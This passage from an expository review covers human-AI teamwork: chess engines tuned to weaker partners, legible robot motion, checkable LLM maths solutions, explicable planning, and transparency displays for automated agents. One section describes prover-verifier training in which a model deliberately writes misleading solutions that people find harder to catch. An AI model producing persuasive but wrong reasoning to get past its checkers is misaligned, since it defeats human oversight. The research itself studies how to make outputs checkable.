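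The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated a partner (r = 0.20, excluding an agent that played at random). Obvious mistakes seem to have affected the ratings. Participants could press a button whenever the partner's last move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43 per cent were for a card that the agent already had enough information to rule out. When the agents played among themselves, Other-Play made this mistake more often than most of the others.

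A strong move can look like a mistake to someone who cannot see far enough ahead. Siu and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later saw as the move that won the game. In a cooperative game, they argue, such a move could destroy a teammate's trust. Designers should therefore train the agent not to make such moves, or explain them to the human beforehand.

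### Choosing moves that a weaker partner can use

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* tested whether a chess engine could win more often by giving up some strength to suit a weaker teammate. Each team paired a strong engine with a weak one. In the main experiments, the weak engine was Maia 1100, which imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. No people took part. The opposing team's strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

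The teams played in two formats. In alternating play, a coin toss before every move decided whether the strong or the weak engine made it, and the two engines could not consult. In hand-and-brain, the strong engine was the brain and Maia was the hand. The researchers built three agents to replace Leela as the strong partner on one of the teams.

The **look-ahead agent** calculates averages much like those in the table above. In alternating play, it simulates the next two turns for every possible move, covering all four combinations of strong and weak players, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain, it averages over the moves Maia is likely to make with each type of piece. It needs a strong engine to evaluate positions and a model of its partner. In alternating play, it also needs models of both opponents.

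The **tree-search agent** combines Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations, and uses no superhuman engine. It looks further ahead than Maia, but along lines of play that are plausible according to Maia's predictions.

The **attuned agent** is a version of Leela trained further on games played by teams of Leela and Maia in the two formats.

Win-share is the proportion of games a team won, counting each draw as half a win, so evenly matched teams score 50 per cent. All three agents beat Leela's team in both formats. The look-ahead agent did best in alternating play, with about 66 per cent, and the tree-search agent did best in hand-and-brain, with 60 per cent. In ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela, the look-ahead agent scored 14 per cent and the tree-search agent less than 1 per cent.

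The agents were therefore much weaker players than Leela but better teammates for Maia. Their weakness alone does not explain this, because Maia scored only 40 per cent when it played hand-and-brain without a strong partner against the team of Leela and Maia.

The researchers also measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. In alternating play, the look-ahead agent's moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, and Leela's by 1.16. Maia, the weaker player on each team, lost 3.37 points per move on the look-ahead agent's team and 4.21 on Leela's. The look-ahead agent's own moves were therefore about a fifth of a point worse than Leela's, but it created a difference of 0.84 points between the two Maias.

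Only part of that gap came from the look-ahead agent helping its teammate. It also set traps for the opposing Maia. In hand-and-brain, the tree-search agent's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, and it seems to have won by provoking errors from its opponents. After it had steered its partner to a different piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela had done the same. The win-shares therefore overstate how much easier these agents made the game for their teammates, and an agent could not gain this way in a task without opponents, such as cooking soup.

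The benefit also depended on how well the agent's model fitted its teammate. The researchers paired look-ahead agents that relied on a generic Maia with models of 23 individual Lichess players. The median win-share was 53 per cent, and 18 of the 23 teams won significantly more than half. But when the teammate was Stockfish, a conventional engine, weakened to Maia's level, agents built for Maia lost to Leela. An agent evidently needs to know what kind of mistakes its teammate makes as well as how well it plays.

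### How people read a move they cannot explain

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club each played a full game of hand-and-brain chess with an AI teammate, choosing on every turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The teammate was a version of Maia with a fixed rating of 1500, a middling club standard. The players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so it was stronger than some of them and weaker than others. The researchers did not tell the players how strong it was.

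Before the game, 14 of the 21 players said they would rather be the hand if their partner was stronger, and so let the partner choose the piece. With a weaker or equal partner, 13 preferred to be the brain. To act on these preferences, the players had to judge the AI's strength from its moves, and they interpreted the moves they could not explain in opposite ways. One wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about". Another kept relying on the AI because it might be seeing further ahead. But two players thought the AI could play good moves and was playing bad ones on purpose.

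Bayes' rule helps to explain the disagreement. When a player cannot see the point of a move, it seems about as likely to come from a partner that sees further as from one that has blundered, so the player keeps whatever they already believed about the partner. One participant found a way to test the AI. When a piece was under attack and obviously had to move, the player chose to be the hand, to see whether the AI would name that piece. The AI's choice was informative because the player already knew the right answer.

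On scales from 0 to 6, the players' average ratings were 3.0 for trust, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for team cohesion, although 13 of them won their games. They changed roles on about a third of their turns, and the moves that followed a change were worse, with an average loss of 0.79 pawns compared with 0.60 on other turns. Nargund and colleagues show only a correlation, so changing roles may have disrupted the players' thinking, or they may have changed when they were already struggling.

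People suspected either a deeper plan they couldn't see or sabotage, even when their partner was an engine that imitates ordinary club players. The experiment did not include a superhuman partner or one built to be skill-compatible, so it cannot show whether the methods that helped Maia would help a person.

### Bringing the play down to the follower

The chess agents needed a model of their teammate in advance, which designers often don't have. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an automated cook for Overcooked-AI that was trained to adjust to its partner during play. It practised with 16 simulated partners of varied styles, including some whose training was cut short so that they would play like beginners. One part of the system picks one of five or six patterns of behaviour based on what is happening in the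 game, and another part carries it out.

In training, such systems tend to collapse into a single pattern that they use with everyone. To prevent this, Ahmad and colleagues added a reward for keeping the patterns distinct:

r = KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )

Here π(a | s, z) gives the probabilities of the cook's actions in situation s under pattern z, and π(a | s) is their average over the patterns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the first set of probabilities differs from the second. If every pattern led to the same actions, the reward would be zero.

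Twenty-four people played with this cook and with one trained by an earlier method. Average scores were about 30 to 75 per cent higher with the new cook across the five kitchens, rising from 80 to 118 in Cramped Room and from 20 to 35 in Forced Coordination. Ahmad and colleagues did not measure whether the players understood the new cook better. Distinct patterns might be easier to recognise, but a cook that changes pattern when its partner's play changes might be harder to predict.

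With language models, the user often has to follow a written solution, and training for strength alone can make it unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to primary-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

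Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can check a solution, which differs from the legibility of movement. To restore it, they trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover was rewarded when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in one role and wrong in the other. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, aiming for it to accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject all wrong ones, however persuasive (soundness).

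Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions that the prover wrote in its helpful role. By the end, people could check these solutions as well as they could before any training, and the model solved more problems. The deliberately misleading solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The method worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed when the verifier was ten times smaller than that or as large as the prover.

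The checkable model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, against 80 per cent for the model trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is known as the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of it by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator earns rewards for convincing the verifier when the solver is right and loses them when the solver is wrong. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, compared with 56.9 per cent for the solver with the translator and 22.3 per cent for a model trained by a version of the older method.

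Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time. Agreement between the answers doesn't show whether the rewritten steps are the ones that produced the answer, so a user could check the result this way and still have a wrong idea of how the partner works. Kim and Lee also didn't test the rewritten solutions on people.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) adapts alternating play from chess to language models. A stronger and a weaker model write a solution together, a coin toss after each word decides which one continues, and the stronger model learns only from the joint solutions that reach the right answer. At the start, 99 per cent of the stronger model's solutions contained a calculation notation that the weaker model did not use. Within 20 training updates, none did. In a comparison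 run where the stronger model learned from solutions it wrote alone, the notation stayed at 99 per cent, so the handovers removed it.

The stronger model's accuracy fell from 39 to 33 per cent, still well above the weaker model's 24. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in the comparison run, so West and colleagues attributed the drop to their simple learning method, and a refined version greatly reduced it. But losing one notation is a narrow test of clarity, and again no people took part. West and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, also used small, old models on primary-school maths, which is very different from the tasks where users might be unable to follow a current model.

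*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that every step in a piece of reasoning may seem to follow from the last even though the reasoning as a whole skips something only a strong model could fill in. A strong model would be a poor judge of such reasoning because it could fill the gap without noticing. Code poses a similar problem. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that sacrifices clarity for speed, and they note that reading code involves several abilities, including tracing what it does, finding bugs and summarising its purpose. A user might be able to summarise a coding agent's program and still miss a bug in it.

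### Raising the follower

All these methods change the partner but not the user. If the partner avoids every move the user cannot follow up, the user never sees what stronger play could achieve. Schut and colleagues instead taught people some of what AlphaZero had learned.

The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They defined a concept as a direction in the numbers that one layer of the network computes for a position, and their search favours directions that involve as few of those numbers as possible. Many of the concepts concern plans that take several moves. The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and another AI agent could learn it from examples and use it. The second filter guards against wasting people's time on concepts that can't be taught, although people and machines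 may differ in what they can learn from examples.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. They first solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculated continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

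| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra correct answers. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no group took both tests without the lesson in between. The players might also have learned something vaguer than the concepts, such as that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves.

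The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something specific. The grandmaster who had moved the bishop straight to e3 saw the point of the detour after studying AlphaZero's continuation, and explained that the pawn on h6 would also give White a target for a pawn advance. On that concept, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If a grandmaster can learn such an idea from four examples, people can understand at least some of a superhuman partner's play. The same lesson might not work for an average player, since these four players could draw on a lifetime of chess to work out what the examples had in common.

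The players' moves also didn't always reflect how well they understood AlphaZero's strategy. In the first test, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn down, but missed some finer points of the plan behind it. After the lesson, the same player chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a new puzzle on that concept. Other players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final test but played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on strategies they knew better. The scoring counted those answers as failures, although the players had at least considered AlphaZero's move, as a teammate must do to anticipate a partner.

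## Acting in ways a partner can read

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves at leisure, but someone working beside a robot has to interpret its movements as they happen. Designers can make this easier by planning the movements with an onlooker in mind. For example, when two objects are left on a table that a person and a robot are clearing, the person can pick up one if they can tell early that the robot is reaching for the other.

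A designer can aim for predictable behavior, which helps an observer who already knows the goal, or legible behavior, which helps one who doesn't. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare predictable behavior to the usual scrawl people use in a diary, and legible behavior to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

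Predictability and legibility conflict when the objects are close together. Anyone who knew the target would expect a straight reach, but the first half of that reach could be heading for either object. A reach that bends away from the wrong object reveals the target sooner, although few people would have predicted it.

### Scoring a reach

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects efficient movement and infers the goal with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. Once the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability of goal G is

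P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost from where the hand is now. The difference between them is the progress the hand has made towards G. (The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.) The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

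Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) shrinks as time passes. A common choice is T − t, where T is the length of the movement, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 30 cm in front of a row of two objects, a cup 5 cm to the left of centre and a dish 5 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the dish, and the observer initially thinks both objects are equally likely. Each path's score is its length in centimetres, with lower scores being better. A direct reach follows a straight line to the dish. A curved reach swings out to 6 cm right of centre after one second, 8 cm after two and 7.5 cm after three, before turning in towards the dish. Both reaches take four seconds and move forward at the same rate.

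After one second, the direct hand is 7.60 cm closer to the dish and 7.06 cm closer to the cup. The difference is 0.54, which gives the dish a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.54), or 63 per cent. The curved hand is 7.89 cm closer to the dish but only 5.37 cm closer to the cup, which gives 93 per cent. Taking four moments in place of the integral:

| Time | Weight | Dish, direct reach | Dish, curved reach |
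|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 second | 3 | 63% | 93% |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 83% | 99% |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 98% | over 99% |
| Legibility score | | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The curved reach is only 2.4 cm longer than the straight one, but the model scores predictability as exp(−cost), so an observer who knew the target would consider the curved reach about 11 times less likely.

Dragan and Srinivasa's algorithm generates legible motion by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. These adjustments exaggerate the motion, which is a standard technique in film animation, although nobody programmed the algorithm to exaggerate.

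### Whether observers agree with the score

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the target, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they stopped it. These participants averaged 6.75 on the legible reaches and 5.73 on the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Guessing at random would have averaged 2.5.

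Other participants imagined the reach before they saw it and then rated how well the video matched. They found the straight reach more predictable for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would reach from the side because its big hand might otherwise knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula needs a cost function that captures what the observer considers efficient, and for an unfamiliar robot there may be no single function that suits everyone. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating people's expectations from movements they demonstrate and from when they step in to correct the robot.

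With two objects, the score keeps rising the further the hand swings out, however absurd the path becomes. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven versions, from no exaggeration to a great deal, on 297 people. Legibility rose up to a moderate limit and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a reach. They were more confident about the target after moderate exaggeration than after none or a lot. Those who saw the extreme version were more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object, a possibility the formula leaves out.

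Legible motion also helped when people worked alongside a robot, which is harder than watching one on video. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination, which made the team less efficient and lowered participants' opinion of the collaboration.

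*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit when people supervised a robot. Sixty people were asked to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it onto the right course when it was about to fail. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a deliberately misleading way. The type of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people foresaw the arm's failures, but with ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

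The task may also have limited how much legibility could help. Half of the planned failures ended beside the correct hole, and a movement that clearly shows which hole the robot is aiming for does not warn anyone that it will miss. People supervising the less competent robot also tended to wait before correcting it. When they corrected a legible or predictable movement, the arm had on average only about 4 per cent of its path left, so they gained little from recognising its target early.

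### Choosing what to do first

The order of a partner's tasks can reveal its strategy, just as the shape of a reach can. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the example of two people assembling a cabinet. If one person first collects all the pieces of the frame, the other can see that they should build the drawers. If the first person fetched each piece only when it was needed, the other would take longer to realize this.

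An automated cook that is going to take over the deliveries could do something similar. While the soup is still cooking, it may be more efficient to add an onion to the second pot before fetching a dish. But a cook might add the onion under almost any strategy, while fetching a dish early probably means it will serve the soup. Fetching the dish first delays the second pot slightly, but the user learns sooner who will do what.

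Faria and colleagues calculate this using decisions instead of positions. Their method rewards each action according to how probable the agent's true goal is, given that action and the situation, and the agent plans ahead to maximize this reward. Each action is scored separately, so a teammate doesn't need to remember earlier ones. For example, an agent heading for one of several apples takes a route that stays well away from the others.

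They tested the method in simulation, with two software agents and no people. The leader knew the order in which the team had to reach its targets, and the follower used Bayesian inference to work out the next target from the leader's moves. The leader moved either efficiently or legibly. The order was fixed in advance, so the experiment tested legible routes between targets, not legible ordering as in the cabinet example.

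In the foraging game, two agents collected six food items on a grid, and both had to stand at an item to collect it. The researchers ran 250 games with each leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the grid sizes. On the other two, the difference was a single step, such as 38 instead of 39 on the smallest grid. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item up to one step sooner on the smaller grids and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest.

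The pursuit game had two hunters and seven prey that ran away. On a 10 × 10 grid, the legible team caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the efficient team. On the two larger grids, the teams were equally fast. Faria and colleagues suggest that the efficient leader heads straight for the prey and so gives them less chance to bunch together, which offsets the advantage of the legible leader's clearer signals.

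These results are close to a best case, because the follower always watched the leader and reasoned much as the legible leader assumed when planning. A person might look elsewhere, or mistake the leader's detour for a change of mind.

### Meeting the user's expectation or changing it

A user who knows the partner's goal may still find its plan baffling. In explicable planning, the partner chooses a plan close to the one the user expects. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of

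cost of the plan + α × difference from the expected plan

where α sets how much the designer is willing to pay to avoid surprising the user. This extends predictability from the path of a hand to a whole plan, and the partner needs a model of what the user believes about the task.

Suppose an automated cook can carry soup to the serving point through a short passage or round the back. The user thinks the passage takes 10 steps and the back route 14, so they expect the cook to use the passage. But the passage floor is wet, which the user cannot see, and crossing it slowly would take the cook 18 steps. If taking the back route counts as a difference of one from the expected plan, the passage scores 18 and the back route 14 + α. When α is above 4, the passage has the lower score, so the cook takes it as the user expects. Each delivery then takes 4 more steps than it would by the back route,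 which over ten deliveries adds up to 40 steps, a tenth of a 400-step session.

The cook could instead take the back route and tell the user that the passage floor is wet. The user would then expect the back route too. In this approach, called model reconciliation, the partner keeps its best plan and looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look best to the user. Saying one sentence is clearly better than wasting 40 steps, though for a single delivery it might be better to lose four steps than to interrupt a busy user. Explicable planning also leaves the user's mistake uncorrected, and a user who still thinks the floor is dry may hurry across it.

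Reconciliation depends on finding the right fact. If the user already knows the floor is wet but believes the cook can cross it at full speed, mentioning the wet floor changes nothing. Reconciliation also helps little when both sides have the same facts but only one can see what follows from them. A chess player looking at AlphaZero's bishop detour can already see every piece on the board, so an explanation would have to supply the reasoning behind the move, not a missing fact. With a partner like AlphaZero, explicable planning could mean giving up many of the moves that make it strong.

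### Revealing what the robot thinks the user wants

In shared control, the robot has to infer the user's goal. For example, people with motor impairments may steer a robot arm with a joystick while software infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell from an efficient movement which one the software has chosen. As a result, they keep steering even when the choice is correct, and they notice mistakes late.

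Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's movement reveal the guess. They score each possible movement a, in situation s, by

L = log [ P(a | s, guessed goal) / P(a | s, most similar other goal) ]

P is the probability that a user with that goal would make the movement. A movement that suits the tissue and the cup equally well scores zero, and one that is four times as likely for the tissue scores log 4, or about 1.4. The robot picks the movement with the best combination of this score and closeness to the guessed object. It takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets nearer to the object, and takes over entirely if the user lets go of the stick.

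Twenty people tried the system in a two-dimensional simulation that paused halfway through each trial. With ordinary assistance, they said the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials and correctly named the object it had inferred in 54 per cent, little better than a coin toss. With a moderate weight on legibility, both figures were 96 per cent. However, the participants knew which object they wanted, so anyone who assumed that the robot had understood them could name the object it had inferred whenever that assumption was right.

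Giving legibility more weight raised both figures to 99 per cent and made the robot seem more intuitive, but ratings of the collaboration did not improve, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent but lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Someone who finds the joystick tiring may prefer the slower task with less effort.

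Liu and colleagues did not directly test cases where the robot was confident but wrong. Legible motion should expose such errors sooner, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the user might see the mistake clearly but still have trouble overriding it.

### Norms as an aid to reading behaviour

People also use social norms to read each other's actions. When two people reach a doorway, the one clearly ahead usually goes first, so the other only has to slow slightly for both to know who will go. Users already know such norms, unlike the private conventions that Hanabi agents develop among themselves.

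*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for norms of this kind in 3,456 short games between 96 people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both wanted to cross an intersection first. Players lost points for changing speed, and the first to cross earned a bonus. If they collided, the vehicle lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150. In the best games, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through.

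Comparing good games with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles. Players did well when the outcome became clear early, when one claimed priority and the other yielded, and when the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. To measure clarity, a neural network trained on the human games estimated the chances of the three possible outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The measure of uncertainty was entropy:

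h = −Σ p log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy, h, is 1.58 bits. If their chances are 90, 8 and 2 per cent, it is 0.54 bits. In the best games entropy fell quickly, and in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

The researchers wrote the three principles into the instructions of language models. The models were too slow to play live, so small programs trained to copy one model's decisions played with people. Pairs of a person and the program that followed the principles scored nearly four times as much as pairs of a person and a program without them, and 43 per cent more than pairs of humans. Much of the gain over the basic program probably came from avoiding collisions, because a program told only to be cautious came within about 12 per cent of the best result.

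A program trained only on the most successful human games did worse than one trained on all of them, apparently because the successful games included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. The rule about who has the advantage mattered most when a program played against a copy of itself, because without the rule nothing led either copy to give way.

A partner that follows familiar norms should be easier to read, and the people who played with the program did score well. But the experiment used a neural network, rather than the players' own judgments, to measure how predictable each game was. It therefore shows that norms improved coordination, but not how well people understood what the program was going to do.

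### When action is a poor signal

**When there are many possible goals, even the most legible movement may not be enough to show which one is intended.** If a third object is added to the earlier example, 10 cm to the right of the dish, then after one second the curved reach gives the new object a probability of 79 per cent and the dish only 19. The straight reach gives the dish 45 per cent. Dragan and Srinivasa also found in their own scenes that the most legible path to the middle object in a row is the straight one, because a bend in either direction points to a neighbour.

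**The observer is not watching.** The score gives most weight to the beginning of a movement, which a busy user may miss. Suppose the user in the two-object example looks up after two seconds and judges only by what the hand does next. A second later, the user would give the dish a probability of 91 per cent if the reach is direct and 89 per cent if it is curved, so the detour no longer helps. A user who is watching may also have a poor view, since a sideways bend is hard to see from the side. According to Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, earlier algorithms assumed an observer who could see the robot's whole configuration at every moment, and a planner should account for where the person is.

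**The detour can take more steps than it saves.** If a legible route adds two steps for the cook and a duplicated dish wastes ten of the team's, the route saves steps on average only when it cuts the chance of duplication by more than 20 percentage points. It cannot do that when the partner has already guessed the goal. A detour may also bring a robot closer to an obstacle than people expect. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) present a method that lets designers set legibility on a continuous scale, so that a robot could move clearly beside a newcomer and efficiently when time is short. They tested it only in simulation, and designers would still need a way to choose the setting for each situation.

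Even when a robot's movement is well planned, a pause can be hard to interpret. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that hesitates may be showing caution, giving way, replanning or failing. They recommend that a robot add a timely signal when its motion remains ambiguous, and that it openly give way or ask the person what they want if motion cannot resolve the ambiguity.

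## What a running explanation should contain

A robot whose movements are ambiguous can also display a message, but the designer must decide what it should say. The automated cook that always takes the nearest open job is a simple example. It has mostly fetched onions so far. Now one soup is ready, another pot needs an onion, and the cook turns towards the dishes. The designer could have it display any of the following messages as it turns.

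| Content | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | "Fetching a dish" | Leave the dishes alone this time |
| Reason | "The dishes are my nearest job" | Expect the same whenever the cook is closer to the dishes |
| Forecast | "Serving in 8 seconds, then back to onions" | Stay clear of the serving point and plan the next trip |
| Confidence level | "70 per cent sure the soup is done" | Check the pot |
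| Decision rule | The whole tree, described below | Predict the cook in situations that have not come up yet |

Under the decision rule, the cook first checks whether a soup is ready. If one is, the cook fetches a dish or an onion, whichever is nearer. If no soup is ready, it fetches an onion when a pot needs one and otherwise waits.

The status message would prevent a duplicated dish if the user read it in time, but it wouldn't help the user predict the next dish. The reason would help next time too, but only if the user kept track of where the cook was standing. The decision rule covers every case but takes the longest to read, even though this cook is very simple.

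### The three levels of transparency

The best-known scheme for sorting such messages comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted the three levels of situation awareness (what is present, what it means and what will happen next) to describe what an agent's display should contain:

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
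- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are.

The cook's status message belongs to level 1, its reason to level 2, and its forecast and confidence to level 3. The decision rule fits less neatly because it gives the reasoning behind the current action but also lets the user work out forecasts that the cook never displays.

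In the original theory of situation awareness, each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require this of a display. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also do not expect more transparency to produce more trust. If the display reveals that an agent is unreliable, its user should trust it less. The aim is for people to accept the agent's advice when it is right (a hit) and reject it when it is wrong (a correct rejection). Higher trust alone therefore does not show that the display worked. They do expect transparency to increase users' workload by giving them more to read, although an agent could offset some of this by doing calculations that users would otherwise do themselves.

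### Unmanned vehicles, and whether the gains hold

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

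According to figures quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of its advice by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding level 3 information, including uncertainty, raised correct use by only another 2 per cent but correct rejections by 14 per cent, so it mainly helped people catch the agent's mistakes. Neither workload nor response time increased, contrary to what Chen and colleagues had expected.

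Trust also rose, but the agent was equally unreliable throughout, so higher trust is not in itself an improvement by the model's standard. The rise in correct rejections is better evidence of improvement because it shows that people did not simply accept more of whatever the agent proposed.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the three-level model. They found promising effects on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. When people only watched the agent, the results were mixed. Twelve of the experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 people to 176.

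All 17 experiments added information cumulatively, so they show what a forecast contributes when the user already has the reasons, but not what it would contribute without them. The suggestion that a hurried user could skip the reasoning is therefore largely untested.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In a separate experiment, Rajabiyazdi had 24 people use a machine-learning system that supports maintenance decisions, and found no evidence that giving a rationale for its output helped them rely on it more effectively. But in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled their group's experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles and found that more transparency made people more accurate and faster,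 lowered their workload and raised their trust.

These conclusions are compatible. The pooled analysis covers variants of one task, in which the extra information bears directly on whether the advice is right, so its result may not hold in a power station or a kitchen. An uncertain average across ten different studies also does not rule out a real benefit in some of them.

The vehicle task also shows a limit to the benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. The detailed display showed how the system had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. If the system had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. With this display, the students accepted more of the good advice and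 decided faster, but they rejected no more of the bad advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. (Over-reliance of this kind is a wider problem with explanations.)

In a further experiment, reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested extra information with and without a recommendation from the system. The information improved people's decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected it to help most without one, because users would then have to work out the answer themselves. People did seem to examine the information more closely when there was no recommendation.

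### When a confidence level helps

Half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a label showing how confident the system was in each piece of advice. "Highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more of the advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. Students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't, because they rejected more good advice along with the bad.

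The labels could do little to help students. The two labels appeared about equally often, and the more confident advice was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the less confident advice. A student who accepted everything would be right 75 per cent of the time, but one who rejected all the less confident advice would be right only 65 per cent of the time. The label could therefore help only if it prompted the student to check the advice and checking revealed the error.

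The same paper contrasts this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots were less likely to follow bad advice when they saw how confident the system was. The system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. If high and low confidence were equally common and there were only two options, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57 per cent of the time, and one who rejected only the low-confidence advice would be right 82 per cent of the time.

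A confidence level is most useful when it changes what the user ought to do. If an AI cook says it is "70 per cent sure the soup is done", a user who can glance at the pot can check, but a user at the far end of the kitchen can do little except go along with the cook or worry.

### Building a house in Minecraft

The vehicle experiments let people study a proposal before acting on it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people who had to work at the same time as their partner, a simulated robot, in the building game *Minecraft*. The robot could gather materials and craft some of the parts, but only the human could build. They passed materials to each other through a shared chest and could not chat.

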